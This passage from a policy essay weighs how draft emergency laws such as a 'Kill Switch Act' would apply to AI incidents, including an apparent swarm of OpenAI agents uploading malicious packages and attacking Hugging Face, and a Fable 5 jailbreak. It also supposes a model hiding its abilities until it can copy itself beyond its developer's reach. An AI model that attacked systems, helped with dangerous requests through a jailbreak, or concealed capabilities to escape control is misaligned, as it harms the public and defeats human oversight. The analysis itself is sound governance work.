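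The minister would also have struggled to satisfy all three parts of the test at once. On 16 July, assuming Hugging Face's systems counted as "relevant", she might reasonably have feared that intruders had tampered with files that hospitals and banks download from it. But she would have had no firm evidence that an AI system in a data centre was the cause. Four days later she would have had that evidence, but the attack had ended, so she would have had much less reason to expect a catastrophe from it.

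### Fable 5 under the same texts

Lieu's office also cited the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law". The order concerned a jailbreak that, as far as Anthropic knew, had not led to any attack. NC12 would not have applied, because nobody had compromised a relevant system.

The Kill Switch Act would not clearly have applied either. The demonstration of the jailbreak may have been structured testing. Even if it was not, Fable 5 had not killed anyone, hidden anything or resisted shutdown, as far as anyone has reported, so the government would have had to call the jailbreak a loss of control. It could have argued that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such requests, that the model helped anyway, and that cybersecurity is "another high-stakes context".

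Anthropic would answer that the model was doing what its user asked, which is not normally called a loss of control. But the bill refers to goals that the "developer or operator" did not intend, and elsewhere mentions operators and users separately, so a goal that only a user intends could count as unintended. On that reading, every successful jailbreak of a large model on a dangerous subject would be a covered incident, which would make the bill's definition much like the standard that Anthropic said would halt all new deployments.

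Anthropic would at least have had a quicker answer. After an order on 12 June, it could have asked for reconsideration by 14 June, and the secretary's five days to respond would have ended by 19 June. The commerce secretary actually withdrew the controls eleven days after that. Anthropic could also have gone straight to the appeals court.

### Proof and time

Past events leave records to examine, unlike an attack that a model might carry out next year. METR, for example, could count and read the messages between OpenAI's agents. An order based on an event is also less likely to stop a capable model that has caused no harm. The cause can still be hard to establish, and it took a week to identify OpenAI's agents, but a judge can weigh evidence about a cause more easily than a prediction about a capability.

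Defining danger by what has happened delays the use of emergency powers, especially when the trigger is a set level of losses. Suppose a rogue model did as much damage as the attack on Marks & Spencer, about $400 million, spread evenly over six weeks. The total would pass $100 million only after ten or eleven days, and accountants would probably need longer to confirm it. Deaths may be quicker to count, but a threshold of ten deaths would still prevent officials from acting until ten people had died.

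Triggers based on conduct can work sooner. According to TechRadar, more than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public software repository, and researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had reported the uploads that month, officials could have investigated a possible loss of control two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Such triggers depend on companies noticing and reporting small incidents. Baroness Harding proposed requiring British companies to report near misses within 72 hours, but Miller says such reports will be voluntary under the bill, if companies make them at all.

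Even prompt reports would come too late if people could no longer stop the system after the first serious incident. A system that hid its abilities until it could copy itself beyond its developer's reach would satisfy the Kill Switch Act in several ways, but the order would go to a company that no longer controlled it. Anyone who thinks this is likely will also want a trigger based on capability, even though capability tests are unreliable.

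Residual clauses bring back open texture, to a degree that depends on the list. The Kill Switch Act's single example does little to limit "another high-stakes context". The word "including" widens the bill even more, because it makes every item on the list only an example. Legislators could remove both the residual clause and "including", and accept that some dangers will fall outside the law until they amend it. After *McBoyle*, Congress took fourteen years to add aircraft to the law on stolen vehicles.
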